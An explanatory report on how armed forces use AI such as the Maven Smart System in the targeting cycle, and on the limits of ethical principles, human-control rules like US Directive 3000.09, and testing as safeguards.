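# Ethical frameworks, human control and testing as safeguards for military AI, and their limits

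## How do armed forces use AI to choose targets, and which safeguards apply?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to help choose and attack targets, as well as for logistics, cyber operations, surveillance and intelligence analysis. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that the Geneva Conventions charge with protecting victims of war, accepts that the existing law of war applies to all these uses, and it worries that the technology will speed up the fighting. In response to such worries, governments publish ethical principles for military AI, say that a human decides on the use of force, and test systems before troops rely on them. How much protection each of these safeguards gives depends on the stage of an attack at which AI is used, so this section follows one strike from beginning to end.

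### One strike, step by step

Soldiers divide an attack into a series of steps called the targeting cycle. In the best-known American version, the steps are "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess". Somebody finds an object, identifies it, decides whether to attack it, attacks, and then assesses the damage. The wording comes from a 1996 prediction by General Ronald Fogleman, then the US Air Force chief of staff, that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. The Air Force later added "engage" and "assess", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the US manual on targeting, uses the same terms for the steps of "dynamic targeting", the pursuit of targets that turn up too late for the advance plan.

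Suppose a force is hunting a mobile missile launcher parked among lorries on the edge of a town, and it uses the Maven Smart System, the US Department of Defense's main targeting software. The data company Palantir builds the system, which came out of Project Maven, founded by the department in 2017. The details here of how it works come from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

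Armed forces first use AI to find possible targets, such as a launcher. Drones and satellites record far more than people can watch. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. In 2022, the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. Maven's computer-vision models scan the images and put a yellow box around anything that resembles a military object. A boxed object becomes a target nomination when a person or the software proposes it for attack.

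An analyst must then confirm that the box contains a launcher and not a crane lorry. Maven helps by combining many kinds of evidence on one map, including drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that before such tools his people spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. The analyst is still responsible for reviewing the AI's label, and CSIS describes that review as quick and straightforward.

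Checking a target means testing the system's nomination against independent evidence, such as a report from an observer on the ground or a sensor feed that the model never processed. It is much weaker for an analyst to look quickly at the same picture, with a yellow box already drawn on it, and agree. Maven's single map makes the independent check easier because analysts can open other evidence with a click, but it doesn't require them to do so.

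AI also supports the decision that follows. An algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons for the strike, and the user can compare them by time to target, distance and fuel. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can search thousands of detections for patterns over time and help analysts develop possible courses of action. Some states also compute an estimate of how many civilians an attack would kill, as ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* noted in April 2025, and commanders use the figure alongside other sources.

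A user can then order the strike from the same screen and watch the result through the same sensors. AI tools also assessed battle damage in the American war with Iran, according to the Washington Post, as quoted by Defense One (2026). A mistaken assessment that the launcher survived can start the whole cycle again.

AI is used in nearly every step, and a person acts at two points, to review the label and to order the strike. Far fewer people now do the work in between. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff to draw on. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but the comparison doesn't show this, because CSIS gives no figure for how many nominations were wrong in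 either cell. Many of the people the software replaced moved data from one machine to another. Automating that work is no loss in itself, but some of those people may also have noticed when a target looked wrong.

The people who remain in the targeting process may also struggle to see how an AI system reached its output. *Mapping AI to The Naval Kill Chain* matched AI methods to each function of the targeting cycle, from finding to assessing. The Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed*, by a retired Army targeting officer, extends that work to the Army's own cycle of decide, detect, deliver and assess. It treats methods whose output cannot be explained as a legal obstacle, because a commander has to justify the attack. Much of current practice fits poorly with that standard, because computer-vision and language models are usually large neural networks, and a user cannot tell from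 them why a lorry was flagged.

### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

Maven is an AI decision-support system, which means it finds, ranks or proposes targets or plans for a person to approve but does not fire. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Israel's Harpy drone, built in the early 1990s to detect and destroy enemy radars, arguably meets that definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The Harpy's age suggests that such a weapon need not contain any modern AI.

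ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains how these weapons select targets. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, shape, movement or radio signals, and it strikes when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. The person who activated it therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. The user of a decision-support system knows which object the strike will hit, but may have no good reason to believe that the object's label is correct.

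Official policy treats software that proposes targets very differently from autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, does not apply to systems that are not weapons. That appears to exclude software that only proposes targets. Known use of the newest AI also differs between the two. Maven has run on Claude, a language model made by the US company Anthropic, but the department is not publicly known to use Claude or any comparable model inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

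The line between targeting software and autonomous weapons may not last. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which assigns targets to a fleet of drones and determines when they strike is selecting and attacking targets in the sense the directive describes, even though the software carries no explosive. The paper says the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover such software, though it also supports the technology and calls for the United States to build it faster. The argument seems right as far as it goes, because if Maven's proposals went straight to a drone without a person approving them, the combined system would do what an autonomous weapon does.

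Weapon systems differ in the role they give a person, which is usually described in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. The Altius drone, made by the US company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on whether to attack. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. Close-in weapon systems, the automatic guns that defend ships against incoming missiles, commonly work this way because there is too little time for anyone to approve each burst. A weapon with no such supervision has the human out of the loop, which is what most people mean by "fully autonomous".

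US policy also defines semi-autonomous weapon systems, which attack only targets or target groups that a person has selected. These include "fire and forget" missiles that steer themselves to a target after launch. This category roughly matches the "human in the loop" category, but less closely when a person selects a group of targets, because one approval can then cover several attacks.

These positions depend at least as much on how a force uses a weapon as on how it was built. Just Security notes that Anduril has marketed the same Altius as having an operator *on* the loop, and the drone can carry out the whole mission by itself. A force that keeps an operator in the loop only by procedure can remove the operator by changing that procedure. People also use the terms inconsistently. *Targeting at Machine Speed* states that commanders remain the final arbiters of lethal force and calls this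 "human-on-the-loop", although a person who must give final approval is in the loop. Either phrase in an official statement may therefore leave unclear what the person has to do before the weapon fires.

### What the law asks of the person who approves

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, puts three duties on those who plan or decide on an attack. Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Fighters who are wounded or surrendering are also protected. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. Precautions in attack means taking constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible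 to verify that the target is lawful, choose weapons and timing that reduce the harm, and call off the attack if the facts turn out to be different.

If the launcher is really a crane lorry, the attack fails the test of distinction. If it is a launcher but stands beside a full apartment block, the attack satisfies distinction but may be disproportionate. If it will drive into open country within the hour, the duty of precautions may require the commander to wait. The yellow box gives only a likely identification based on the object's appearance. It doesn't show who is nearby, what the strike would gain or whether there is a less harmful way to gain it.

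Appearance is often not enough to distinguish military targets from civilian ones. The ICRC separates objects that are military by nature, such as warships, from objects that become military objectives through their use or purpose. A house that fighters use as a command post still looks like a house, and it becomes a civilian object again when they leave. People are even harder to classify, because someone can surrender after being nominated as a target but before the strike. The ICRC holds that humans must make these determinations and answer for them, whatever tools they use. The person who activates an autonomous weapon has to make them in advance, for every strike it might carry out across the whole area and period in which it is active. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits on targets, place and duration.

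### The three safeguards

Ethical principles are the first safeguard to apply in the life of a system. They set out what a defence ministry expects of any AI it builds or buys, and they guard against the ministry fielding a system before anyone has decided what it is for, who is responsible for it, and how to switch it off.

Requiring a human to make the decision guards against machine errors that nobody stops and attacks for which nobody is held responsible. Officials mention this safeguard most readily. In June 2026 a Department of Defense official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that policy included "ensuring a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software.

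Testing guards against systems that work on the test range but fail in combat. The risk is greater in war than in most other uses of AI because the enemy is trying to cause such failures. The ICRC points out that training data can lose its value soon after fighting starts, as each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other. The US directive therefore calls for testing in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, and for retesting when a system changes.

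The safeguards depend on each other more than official statements suggest. A commander can judge how far to trust a target the system nominates only if someone has measured how often the system is wrong, and under what conditions. Testing never covers every situation, so its defenders rely on a person to catch what it missed. Ethical principles add little if both testing and human review fail. If the person has no time to check the nominations, the attacks will have whatever error rate the system has in the field.

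The central doubt about all three is that a person may approve an attack without the time or evidence to check it. The ICRC calls such a person a "human rubber stamp" and warns that pressure strengthens automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Defense One describes the same danger in Maven, where the push for speed threatens to overwhelm the planners who have to validate the data.

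The opposing case is that AI may make attacks more accurate, and that people make grave errors without it. The US government argued in a 2018 white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that automated identification and selection of targets can let weapons hit military objectives with less risk to civilians. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) describes drone crews who react more slowly and make wrong decisions because of fatigue and mental overload. Both sides could be right, because a system might make fewer mistakes per strike than tired people do and still leave nobody able to catch the ones it makes.

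## What do the official ethical frameworks require?

Since 2020 the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO have published ethical principles for military AI, and larger groups of states have endorsed joint declarations on it. The texts contain much the same principles: people should stay responsible, systems should work reliably, and somebody should be able to switch a system off. They differ more in their level of detail and in who has to follow them.

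### The five American principles

The US Department of Defense adopted its ethical principles for AI in February 2020. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had proposed them and gave its supporting arguments in the *DIB AI Principles supporting document*. The principles apply to both combat and non-combat uses, according to *AI Ethical Principles*, an article from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which led the department's AI work at the time.

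Under the principles, military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The US Department of Defense's *A Closer Look* gives the official wording. "Responsible" means staff exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain answerable for the AI they develop, deploy and use. "Equitable" means the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. For example, a targeting model might make more mistakes in towns if nearly all the missile launchers in its training images were in deserts. "Traceable" means the relevant people understand the technology well enough for their jobs, and its methods, data sources and documentation are auditable.

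"Reliable" means that each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and that the department tests it within those uses for as long as it is in service. This is the most concrete of the five principles for an engineer, because a model that passed its tests over deserts is not cleared for use over towns. "Governable" means that the department commits to building systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to keeping the ability to "disengage or deactivate" any that show unintended behaviour, according to the copy of the text in AQMeN's *US Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

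None of the five principles contains a number or rules out any kind of system, and two of them rely heavily on the open-ended word "appropriate". The "Responsible" principle does not require a person to approve each attack. Directive 3000.09 addresses that question for weapons, in similarly open-ended language.

The department then tried to turn the principles into assigned tasks. In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense reaffirmed them in a memorandum, *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense*, and added six "tenets" for carrying them out. In its 2022 Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, the department divided the tenets into 64 lines of effort, such as developing tools and processes, and assigned each to an office. This history comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO),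 which audits federal agencies for Congress. Under the Pathway, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office is responsible for writing guidance, and the armed services and agencies are responsible for carrying it out. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were still incomplete, according to a summary of the GAO review in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

These documents are fairly soft policy. In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, said of the 2021 tenets that "it's a memo, right, at the end of the day", and contrasted them with a department instruction. She added that the department had signalled that its staff should implement the tenets. Reinier's *AFC, AITF support DOD's ethical principles for AI*, an Army article from 2020, likewise describes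 the principles as a guide for all the services.

The principles are still in force. GAO writes about them in the present tense and defines Responsible AI as the department's approach to implementing them. In 2026 the department agreed to both of GAO's recommendations for repairing the programme, which would make little sense if it had dropped the principles. Their place in the newest policy is less certain. The department's January 2026 AI strategy keeps the phrase "Responsible AI" but ties it to using models free of usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. GAO names none of the five principles in its account of that strategy.

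### The British instruction and NATO's principles

The United Kingdom went further in specifying procedures. The UK Ministry of Defence's policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) sets out five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The ministry drew them up with a government technology unit, according to RTAU's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022). In November 2024 the ministry followed them with an instruction to its staff, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936.

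JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended good practice. Under human-centricity, a project team must identify everyone the system affects, including the targets of military action, and assess the impact on each group. The "understanding" requirement is weaker than its name suggests. The ministry concedes that it can be impossible to explain a particular decision by a machine-learning system in human terms, and it relies on testing to show the overall level of risk. This position is more permissive than that of *Targeting at Machine Speed*, which treats unexplained output as a legal obstacle.

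Each use of AI also gets an ethical risk rating, which determines who has to approve it. The organisation running the project approves uses with a minor or moderate risk. Major risks go to a defence-wide committee. Severe and critical risks go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Uses of AI in weapons effects get special attention.

The rating is based on residual risk, the risk that remains if all the controls are in place and working as intended. If the main control on targeting software is an analyst who reviews each nomination, assessors rate the software as if the analyst catches the errors. A tool whose reviewers have no time to check anything could then get a lower rating, and a less senior approver, than its actual risk warrants. Assessors could avoid this by measuring how well the reviewers perform before counting them as a control.

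JSP 936 also makes particular people accountable. Each major organisation in the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its executive board must send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes the officers' work since then. Under JSP 936, staff must stop using or developing a system whose ethical risks are unacceptable until they can manage those risks.

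The instruction allows some flexibility. Its cover note calls it an "ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist, and a project that cannot meet a requirement may depart from it after assessing and managing the added risk. There is also no list of forbidden systems. The ministry holds that compliance depends on how a system does something, and that developers could probably deliver almost any concept acceptably by changing the design until it allows meaningful human control.

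NATO adopted six principles of responsible use in its 2021 AI strategy: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. All except lawfulness closely resemble American principles, and the British Ministry of Defence describes its own principles as closely aligned with NATO's. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI when the ministry published JSP 936.

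### The declarations between states

In February 2023 the United States promoted its approach internationally with a political declaration on military AI. Under the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, as reproduced by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, military AI must comply with international law and stay within "a responsible human chain of command and control". According to the annotated version in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, states should also minimise unintended bias and accidents, and apply their safeguards at the relevant stages of a system's life. The declaration's detailed measures repeat much of the 2020 American wording, including well-defined uses, auditable methods and the ability to disengage a system that behaves in unintended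 ways.

The State Department called the declaration a set of "non-legally binding guidelines" (quoted in MeriTalk's *State Dept Offers Best Practices for International Military Use of AI*). By November 2023, 47 states had endorsed it, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*.

A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague the same month as the declaration. The first ended with a "call to action" that both the United States and China signed. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reported that critics objected that it was not legally binding and did not deal with AI-guided drones. More than 60 countries endorsed the document from the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, according to the Singapore research school RSIS (2026).

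The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, did worse, with only about a third of the attending countries endorsing its text that week. According to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026), officials from 85 countries discussed the 20-point text, which covered matters such as human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and training. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that the United States and China both declined to endorse it. Several delegates told Waldersee that strained relations between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign. RSIS notes that this was the first REAIM outcome document that neither power supported.

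More states joined later, and *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Spain, the host, listed 45 by July 2026. They include the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Turkey, Pakistan and Ukraine, but not the United States, China, Russia, India or Israel. The list has 24 of NATO's 32 members. Poland and the three Baltic states are not among them; all four border Russia and may have the strongest reasons in the alliance to want new weapons quickly. The Reuters report, as carried by Dawn, describes the problem as a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each government hesitates to accept limits that its rivals might ignore.

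China's official position supports rules on military AI more than its record on REAIM suggests. In a 2021 position paper, China asked states to keep weapon systems under human control, and at the 2023 summit it recommended working through the United Nations. Neither statement commits China's armed forces to any particular test or procedure.

Israel's military said in April 2024 that its information systems are only tools for the analysts who identify targets, and that these analysts must independently examine whether each target is lawful. That is a demanding standard, closer to checking the target itself than to reviewing a label, but the statement doesn't show whether analysts met it in practice. Israel was not among the first 31 states to endorse the Political Declaration, according to DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI*. Sixteen more states had joined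 by the end of the month the list came out, so the list shows little about Israel's later view.

| Text | Role it gives to people | Most concrete demands | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US principles (2020) | Use appropriate judgment and stay responsible | Defined uses, testing, an off switch | Department of Defense staff, as policy |
| NATO principles (2021) | Clear responsibility and accountability | Traceability, governability | Allies, as a political commitment |
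| UK policy (2022) and JSP 936 (2024) | Meaningful human control | Risk ratings, named officers, yearly statements | Ministry staff, as compulsory internal policy; suppliers through their contracts |
| Political Declaration (2023) | A responsible human chain of command | Auditable methods, testing, an off switch | Nobody, legally |
| REAIM outcome (2026) | Oversight of AI-enabled weapons | Risk assessment and training | Nobody, legally |

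None of these texts is a law or a treaty, and none sets its own penalty for a breach. The law of armed conflict binds states whether or not they endorsed the texts. The principles could still add to that law by requiring a ministry to build systems that let commanders obey it.

### From "governable" to a working off switch

How much the official ethical frameworks add depends on how developers apply their principles to a particular system. For example, a team might have to apply the principle that AI should be governable to the software that put a yellow box around a possible missile launcher.

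The team first has to decide what "unintended behaviour" means for this tool. The obvious case is labelling crane lorries as launchers. Some errors are bound to happen, so the team has to write down how many are acceptable and in what conditions, for example in daylight drone video of a certain kind of terrain. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. JSP 936 requires teams to define the operating context and explain it to the operators and to whoever owns the risk.

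Next, the software needs logs. For each nomination, it could store the image, the time, the model version, the model's confidence in its label, the analyst's decision, and the result of any later independent check. These logs also serve the "traceable" principle. Without them, nobody would notice if the error rate doubled after the enemy began covering its launchers with tarpaulins.

For the stop function to work, a named officer must be able to remove the model's labels from every analyst's screen within a set time, and the targeting cell must be able to carry on by hand. Carrying on by hand is harder than it looks, because a cell like the one in the Maven exercises has about 20 people, while its predecessor could draw on more than 2,000. If the cell switches its software off in the middle of a battle, it cannot call back the larger staff, so its commander will be reluctant to give the order.

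An auditor could inspect all of this. They could read the specification, a sample of log entries and the record of the last drill, rerun an old nomination on the stored version of the model, and ask for the name of the officer with authority to stop the system.

Suppose the logs record 400 independently checked nominations in a month, and 40 were wrong. If the specification allows a 5 percent error rate, the system has failed and the officer has to act. If the specification requires only "acceptable performance", the auditor can confirm that the logs exist and that the switch works, but has no basis for deciding whether somebody should have used the switch. The same audit would pass a system with 20 wrong nominations and one with 80, so oversight can fail even when all the equipment works.

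A limit on errors also needs a minimum number of checks. Suppose the limit is 5 percent but a system's true error rate is 10 percent. If analysts independently check 40 nominations a month, a system exactly at the limit would produce two errors on average. The system with the 10 percent rate would produce two or fewer in about 22 percent of months, and would then appear to meet the limit. With 400 checks a month, the average at the limit is 20 errors, and the same system would produce 20 or fewer less than once in a thousand months. These figures assume that errors occur independently. In practice they tend to cluster, because one new kind of camouflage can cause many errors in a day, so the team needs even more checks.

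JSP 936 nearly closes the gap. Teams must define performance targets and show that the system meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk. But the instruction sets no targets, provides no scale of dependability, and leaves the risk owner to judge whether the evidence is adequate. Staff must monitor performance in service "at an appropriate rate". The ministry also warns that in machine learning the link between what a system is supposed to do and how its software does it is "often lost", which makes it hard to confirm that a requirement has been met.

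Leaving the numbers out is reasonable because the same instruction covers personnel software and targeting software, and no single error rate would suit both. Someone at a lower level then has to choose one. In Britain, however, the requirement for an "appropriate rate" of monitoring does not yet translate into concrete contract terms, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*.

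The ministry offers a way around the problem, which is to argue that the AI is at least as good as the people or system it replaces. This would be a sensible test for targeting, and it would answer the point that tired humans also make grave errors, but it works only if somebody has measured how well the humans perform.

American defence purchasing rules have a similar weakness. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applies the US defence department's rules for buying software to an imaginary targeting-AI programme. The rules cover AI testing explicitly only when the programme adds supplementary guidance from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. That guidance contains the AI-specific measures and the method for describing operating conditions, which the core testing rules do not fully include. A programme manager in a hurry could follow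 only the core rules and miss much of what matters in testing AI.

Civilian regulators have left the same gap. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) examined 37 British and European documents on checking AI in public services and found that they call for testing and oversight but largely let suppliers and public bodies choose the measures and thresholds. Military secrecy is therefore not the main cause of this gap, although it makes the missing numbers harder for outsiders to notice.

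### Whether the principles change anything

Supporters of the principles can point first to the rules for purchasing. Pollard (2025), a British defence minister, told Parliament in *Defence* that AI bought from outside must meet the same standards under JSP 936 as AI the ministry builds itself. The ministry's Defence AI Centre has since produced a handbook for industry, which the law firm Burges Salmon has described for suppliers. It contains templates, checklists, a map of the evidence required and routes for escalating problems. A company that wants a contract has to produce the required documents, and may find faults while doing so.

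JSP 936 treats training as critical and calls for exercises with unusual cases that stress both the operator and the machine, so that users learn when to distrust the system. Allies who share data and software also need a common basis for trusting each other's systems. The US defence department adds that trust speeds adoption, because commanders hesitate to use tools they do not understand.

There are signs of this in the United States. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny reports that nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or taken steps towards it, and that most of the people working on the projects told GAO they had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.

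Most of the critics' evidence comes from the same survey. Officials on four of the ten projects said that their requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, as NPR reported. The Air Force told GAO that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. That is a direct failure to be "traceable", which the department can fix only by demanding access in its contracts. Ten projects are too few to represent the 378 uses of AI that the department had reported by February 2026, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Still, four failures in ten is a poor result six years after the principles came out, because writing them into a project's requirements is the easiest step.

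The programme has also been short of staff and attention. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office running it had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. The council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny, and officials in four parts of the department told GAO that they had problems during that time that the council could have helped with. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) include the statement "Responsible AI is not free" and a call to budget for training and technical assurance.

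Critics worry more about self-assessment than about vague rules, and they are probably right to, because a vague rule can work if a sceptical outsider applies it. But under both the American and the British arrangements, the organisation that wants the system also gathers most of the evidence that it is fit for use. Powell and Oswald (2024), who studied how British national security bodies could assess AI, recorded the concern that the process can easily become "a rubber-stamping exercise" if the buyer does not look hard enough. A June 2026 analysis by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow found eight areas of difficulty in applying JSP 936, including managing evidence and the interaction between people and AI, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*.

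NATO's certification standard could bring in an assessor from outside the organisation if allies agree to let one see their systems and the standard contains numerical criteria. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that the 2026 REAIM text also prioritises putting principles into practice. The United States, which has written more of these principles than anyone else, did not endorse the text.

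## How much human control do the rules require?

The main American rule on human control of weapons is Directive 3000.09. It neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each attack. The Department of Defense first issued it in 2012 and replaced that version with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). President Trump ordered another rewrite in June 2026, but *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) still cited the 2023 text in mid-September.

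### What the directive asks of designers and operators

The directive classifies a weapon as autonomous if it can select and attack targets by itself once someone has activated it. Selecting a target means identifying a specific target or group of targets to attack. The classification does not depend on how sophisticated the software is.

A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. This definition depends on what the department intends the weapon to do, while the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what it can do. A drone that can find its own targets, but that the department intends to use only against targets a person has selected, arguably meets both definitions.

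The term "specific target group" covers a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model. An operator who tells a weapon to attack any tank of that model has therefore not selected a target, and the weapon is acting autonomously.

The central rule applies to both classes. Designers must build weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. Because this rule governs design, a weapon can meet it even if nobody exercises judgment at the moment of attack. Those who authorise or operate the weapon have a separate duty to act with "appropriate care" and to follow the law of war and their rules of engagement.

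Some of the supporting requirements are more concrete. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch its functions on and off. The weapon must finish its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or prompt an operator for further input.

The US government has deliberately kept the word "appropriate" flexible. In an August 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it argued that "there is not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. The right level could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of one weapon. The research service adds that human judgment here means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

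### Which weapons need senior approval

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both times. The third signatory is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need.

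At the development stage, the three officials check whether the design allows appropriate judgment, keeps attacks within limits of time and place, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need a preliminary legal review and a test plan. At the fielding stage, they need a completed legal review and a demonstration that the controls, training and procedures let people exercise that judgment. A working group of officials, including lawyers and testers, advises them.

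Laboratory research and early prototypes come before either review. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive does not cover this stage and "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

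- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the department intends them to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with personnel, or ships, aircraft and vehicles with people on board, by attacking equipment during a sudden or overwhelming attack;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels by attacking equipment;
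- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a jammer.

"Operator-supervised" means that the weapon is designed to let an operator stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A ship's automatic guns fit the exemption for crewed vessels. The case for exempting them is strong because an incoming missile leaves no time for approval and is not a civilian object.

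The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is harder to justify. It does not require a sudden or overwhelming attack, and Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that a great deal depends on the word "defending". A robot carrying supplies through enemy territory could have an autonomous gun without senior approval and fire on tanks it met, as long as it did not target people, although Kallenborn pointed out that tanks usually have people inside.

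The 2023 text also extended the exemption for bases and crewed vehicles to networked defences, in which the weapon and its supervisor are in different places. Paul Scharre, a specialist in military autonomy at the Center for a New American Security, drew attention to this change. If the network fails, the supervisor may be unable to see what the weapon is doing or to stop it. The weapon would still meet the definition, which requires only that it be designed for supervision.

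Little public evidence shows how the reviews work in practice. In 2019, seven years after the first directive, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo one. In January 2023 an official told campaigners only that the department could not comment on individual systems, according to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The rule may still have had an effect. Some leaders in the department saw the process as "a de-facto bureaucratic barricade" to developing autonomous systems, according to the legal publication Lawfare, so they may never have proposed a weapon that would need a review.

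### One munition in three modes

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose the force hunting the missile launcher has one with three settings. In pick mode, an operator looks at the video and chooses the launcher, and the munition homes in on it. In veto mode, the munition chooses a target and attacks it unless a supervising operator stops it. In search mode, the operator sets an area and a type of target, launches the munition, and has no further part in the attack.

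| Mode | Class under Directive 3000.09 | Place of the human | Senior review if the weapon has only this mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | Semi-autonomous | In the loop | None |
| Veto | Operator-supervised autonomous | On the loop | Before development and before fielding |
| Search | Autonomous | Out of the loop | Before development and before fielding |

The launcher hunt needs senior review even though the operator can veto an attack, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence. The same munition, also subject to an operator's veto, would need no senior review to protect a base by hitting a wave of incoming drones, but it would need that review to protect the base by attacking soldiers.

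A munition sold with all three settings needs both reviews, because the directive explicitly includes weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. But a munition that could search alone may be exempt from them if the department intends to use it only in pick mode. Field commanders would then need the senior approvals to change the setting, because the directive forbids them to use or modify an exempt weapon outside its exemption without those approvals. Adding search mode later through a software update would also require a review.

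Real weapons come close to each mode. According to Just Security, operators controlled early versions of the American Switchblade 600 until the final dive. Anduril markets the Altius as having an operator on the loop, which is veto mode. Russia's V2U drone can reportedly find, choose and attack targets with no operator. CSIS is more cautious about the V2U, writing in one passage that nobody has fielded a drone with complete onboard autonomy and that Russia "has come closest".

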